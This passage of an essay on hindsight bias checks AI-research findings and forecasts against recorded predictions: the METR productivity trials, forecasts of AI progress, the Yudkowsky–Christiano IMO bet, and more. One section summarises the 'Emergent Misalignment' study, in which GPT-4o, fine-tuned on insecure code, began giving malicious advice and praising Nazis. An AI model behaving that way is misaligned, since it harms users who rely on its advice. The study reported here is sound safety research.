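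Yudkowsky's advice to try to be shocked looks a lot like the instructions that failed, and it doesn't say how a reader could tell when the shock was enough. He also uses a better method on readers, though he doesn't recommend it. He says that he might have reversed the results again, which makes readers take the opposite of each finding seriously. Fischhoff's 1976 report similarly advises asking, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?" Fischhoff admitted at the time that he had no evidence this worked. The 1977 experiments provide some evidence that it works when the reader also explains why the opposite might have been true.

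Yudkowsky's other remedy is to write predictions down. Blank and colleagues tested something close to this on 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, recording their questions and analysis plans before seeing the results. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that preregistration was unrelated to how expected the researchers said their results were (r = −0.01). Blank and colleagues conclude that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

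That conclusion may be right, but the correlation doesn't establish it. Researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may differ in other ways, such as how bold their hypotheses are. Both groups may also have been equally biased. In any case, a recorded forecast is meant to let people look up what they predicted, and they can do that however obvious the result seems afterwards.

### Some findings really are easy to guess

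Murphy's complaint is old. An article on teaching from the Society for the Teaching of Psychology quotes E. C. Sanford, who in 1906 passed on a definition of psychology as "the science of what everybody knew beforehand, anyway." Hindsight bias can't be the whole reason people keep saying this. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who had read that the British won rated that outcome 57% likely, but students who weren't told the outcome still rated it 34% likely.

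The foresight ratings from Munnich and colleagues show the same thing for research. They asked students who had not seen the results how surprised they would be by each, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all." The average rating was 1.5 for the finding that older people remember less of a crime scene than younger people, and between 2.6 and 2.7 for the findings on fonts and on changing test answers. The students had just explained how each result could have come about, which probably lowered all the ratings, and being unsurprised is easier than making a correct prediction. Still, they found one of the four studies much less surprising than the others without the benefit of hindsight.

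A finding that people could have guessed may also be only roughly true. Education Week's *Column One* (1991) reports a defense of education research by N. L. Gage of Stanford University. His example was the principle that students who spend more time on a subject learn more of it. Few people would doubt this, but Gage cited a study of spelling lessons from around 1900 to argue that research had shown the matter to be more complicated.

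Forecasts give a stricter test than ratings of surprise. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, had people predict which of 28 published studies would replicate. Sixteen did, or 57%. Forecasters predicted 65% in a survey and 70% in prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes. Market prices correlated moderately with replication (r = 0.43), but with so few studies the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. The survey correlation was weaker (r = 0.26) and could be zero. So the forecasters had some idea of which findings would replicate, but were too optimistic. They were judging published results, which is easier than predicting a result from a description of the method.

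Their optimism matters for the essay because Yudkowsky treats a surprising finding as a fact that the reader's model failed to predict, but the finding itself is sometimes wrong. Readers seem to allow for this. In seven of eight comparisons, Munnich and colleagues found that people who were more surprised by a result thought it less likely to replicate. These are correlations between two opinions, so they don't show that surprising findings fail more often.

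Even without such a link, the general failure rate is high enough to change how shocked a reader should be. The blog Replication Index cites Tyner and colleagues (2026), who replicated only about half of the originally statistically significant claims they examined. Suppose, very roughly, that half of published results reflect the truth and the other half are no better than coin flips. Under model A, the true result had a 20% chance, so the published report had a 35% chance (half of 20% plus half of 50%). Under model B, the report had a 65% chance. A reader who started out undecided should lower their confidence in A to 35%, not to 20%. On these numbers, the reader whose flattering memory left A at 32% trusted the journal too much and moved slightly too far.

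## Were AI results predictable before they were known?

AI research is a good place to test Yudkowsky's argument because many people in the field write down their forecasts. It helps to ask separately whether anyone predicted a result, whether the evidence at the time supported it, and whether it seems obvious now. Answering the first question requires a recorded forecast. The evidence may have supported a result that nobody predicted, and a result may seem obvious now even though the evidence didn't support it. Detecting hindsight bias also requires a group of people who know the result and estimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand, so that their estimates can be compared with the forecasts.

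Most of the recorded forecasts about AI turned out wrong, and not always in the same direction.

### A finding that surprised researchers

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues published "Emergent Misalignment." They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, and trained it further on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes the user hadn't asked for and didn't mention them. The model then sometimes behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by giving malicious advice or praising Nazis. The effect went away when the researchers used secure code instead, and mostly went away when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class.

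In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, says the team also asked people to predict the result without revealing that the team already had it. People didn't expect it, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a later paper on the causes of the effect, describes what is probably the same survey as a pre-registered survey of experts. Evans calls it "a little survey" and gives no numbers, so we don't know how confident people were in their wrong predictions.

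That is still better evidence than the soldier list, because these people had to guess. But the team already thought the result was surprising when it ran the survey, so the survey doesn't show how often experts are wrong about AI findings in general.

Explanations came later. Evans suggests that an assistant who is kind and honest about everything except Python code would be a very odd character, rare in the text the model learned from, so the model more easily becomes bad in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers some support for this. It found that a model can learn the narrow bad habit alone, but that being bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution.

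This may well be right. But if GPT-4o had only learned to write insecure code, that would have been even easier to explain, since the training was all about code. Evans grants that neural networks can learn such narrow habits and says there is no full explanation yet. Weaker models trained on the same code also showed much less of the effect. Anyone who finds the main result obvious can ask whether they would have predicted that too.

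Yudkowsky's own reaction was close to what his essay recommends. *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!* (Clark, 2025) quotes him as writing "I wouldn't have called this outcome." He gave no probability, but an admission of surprise is more believable than a claim of foresight, because hindsight bias leads people to overstate what they foresaw. He added that this was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good qualities, including the habit of writing secure code, were becoming linked inside the model.

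Some people were less surprised. In an online discussion, one commenter wrote that they would have predicted this kind of thing five years earlier, since they had always expected training to generalize in strange ways. To see how much credit that expectation would deserve, suppose one person gave a 90% chance to some strange generalization and thought 20 kinds equally likely, so that this particular kind got 4.5%. A second person who gave strange generalizations only 10% in total, divided the same way, would have given it 0.5%. The first person would deserve more credit for giving the actual result nine times the probability that the second did, but would still have thought it very unlikely.

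Without a record, nobody can check that the first person's figure really was 90%. Another commenter, in a similar discussion, said it was hard not to feel that new results merely confirmed what they had always believed.

### The trial of AI tools

The best set of forecasts comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks on large software projects they already knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

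| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Programmers' own estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

All three groups of forecasters got the direction of AI's effect wrong. The programmers could still tell long tasks from short ones, since the times they forecast for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (r = 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

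The outside experts expected a large speedup, even though they had read detailed descriptions of the study and the projects, and most or all of them could earn up to $50 or $100 for accurate forecasts. The slowdown is easy to explain now that it is known. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions the programmers accepted less than 44% of the time. An expert programmer who knows a project well has little to gain from an unreliable assistant. But the outside experts already had some of these facts when they made their forecasts.

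The programmers who believed AI had saved them time were judging their own experience before they learned the result, so their belief isn't hindsight bias. To measure that bias, METR would have needed a hindsight group of experts who knew about the slowdown. The emergent misalignment survey also lacked such a group, so although both studies show poor foresight about AI, neither measures hindsight bias.

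METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, pointed the other way. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

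METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason, and these are probably the tasks on which AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed programmers up.

The experts' forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025. But a reader can now find it obvious either that AI slows good programmers down or that it speeds them up, depending on which report they saw last.

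People's memories of that period are no substitute for the trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. For the first figure, respondents were recalling roughly the period when METR measured a slowdown, though they were different people and were estimating the value of their work, not its speed. The last figure is a recorded forecast, which METR hopes to check by surveying the same people again, although their estimates in 2027 may also be too high.

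### Guessing which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a forecaster reads about two research ideas with the same goal and says which did better on a set of standard benchmarks. Unlike with the soldier list, nobody can pass just by suspecting a trick. Someone who knows nothing should get half of the answers right.

The researchers suspected that language models could learn to do this better than human experts, because a model can read far more papers. But the leading early-2025 models they tried without special training, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on the outcomes of past comparisons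 did at least as well as leading models. The data came from public leaderboards in language processing, so the finding may not carry over to other fields.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* helps show what the earlier evidence supported. If a model that has seen only earlier research can pick the winner more often than chance, that research contained a clue, whether or not any human noticed it. It is hard to be sure that the model hasn't already read the answer, so the most useful part of the paper is its test on new, unpublished projects.

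### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including Todd's own.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
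| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, for a problem of this kind), 7% chance by December 2027 (Todd) | OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 |

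Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters and still missed FrontierMath by 62 points. Anyone who now says that progress in mathematics was bound to be this fast should have to show a forecast from 2024 or 2025. A few people can. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with predicting it in July 2025, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy." Schmidt deserves credit, but when many people make predictions, somebody will usually be right, so one success is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

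It is harder to say whether the evidence supported a higher forecast. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, which can be a sensible forecast even though it turned out to be wrong.

The misses in the table are also less independent than they look. If AI improves faster than expected, mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue will all tend to beat their forecasts, so the misses are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones.

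Some forecasts were too high. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress toward superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, which is also what they would have found the first time if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Todd points out that it had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

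Sceptics' predictions can also be checked. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu examined the claims of a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company." In 2025, Meta's revenue grew by 22%, to $201 billion, and its operating profit by 20%. Zitron didn't say when Meta would fail, so his claim isn't strictly false yet. Asking forecasters for dates makes their predictions easier to test.

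### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Christiano wrote up the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

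In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their systems had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. There was some room to quibble, because Christiano and Yudkowsky had sometimes talked about the end of 2025 and sometimes about the contest itself, and had used different probabilities along the way. Christiano explained this in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. But the market settled on yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

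Yudkowsky won the bet, but it would be wrong to say that he predicted the gold medal. At 16%, he thought it about five times likelier not to happen. What he did was give it twice the probability that Christiano gave it, which earns him one "bit" of credit:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought a much smaller shift would be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

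Other people were closer. One commenter under Christiano's post gave 30%, and another bet the market price down from 58% to 40% and thought it a bargain. Anyone who now remembers that only Yudkowsky saw this coming, or that nobody could have, is therefore mistaken.

Christiano also wrote down in advance what the result would mean. A gold medal would raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. By the rule in "Conservation of Expected Evidence," the absence of a gold medal then had to lower it slightly:

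(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 0.24.

This is more useful than a bare forecast, because it makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result never mattered.

By the summer of 2025, the IMO medal was much less surprising than it would have been in 2021. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve. This sounds like the hindsight Yudkowsky warns about, but the article's author had written that March, after models did badly on a similar American contest, that they seemed to have much of what they needed and that small improvements could be enough for them to do well.

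Epoch AI also found that the contest was unusual, because only once before since 2000 had at least five of the six problems been of easy or medium difficulty. The sixth was extremely hard, and both systems failed it, which fits Christiano's separate estimate of under 4% for solving the hardest problem. With a more typical set of problems, the systems might have missed gold, and Christiano's 8% forecast would have looked sound. Because the outcome depended so much on the choice of problems, the bet is weak evidence about whose view of AI is better.

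### Yudkowsky's own record

Critics have held Yudkowsky to the same standard. In an online debate about how far people should defer to his estimates of AI risk, one critic listed predictions from different stages of his career that seemed dramatic and overconfident. For example, as a young man he thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. The critic argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

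The critic later explained that they had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old material, and then listed the examples that came to mind first. In the original post, they called the examples cherry-picked but didn't describe this process, which they came to see as a significant oversight. They also conceded that they had not properly supported the post's main conclusion, though they still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias toward overconfidence.

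This is the same selection problem as with Lazarsfeld's five findings, and a list of successes compiled by admirers would be no better.

One defender of Yudkowsky appealed to hindsight bias, arguing that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. People who now find the arguments about AI risk familiar, on this view, can't easily see how much worse they would have done at inventing them. This extends to Yudkowsky his essay's complaint that researchers get too little credit. The defense is plausible, but nobody can test it by asking people who have never encountered those arguments to invent them in the conditions of twenty years ago.

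The critic answered that a person can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually accurate probabilities. That seems right, so the defense, even if true, is a better reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously than to adopt his probability estimates.

To judge the numbers, someone would have to collect all of Yudkowsky's dated predictions, including the Olympiad bet, under a rule fixed in advance and compare them with other people's forecasts on the same questions. Christiano reports that he and Yudkowsky also looked for claims to bet on that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved soon enough.
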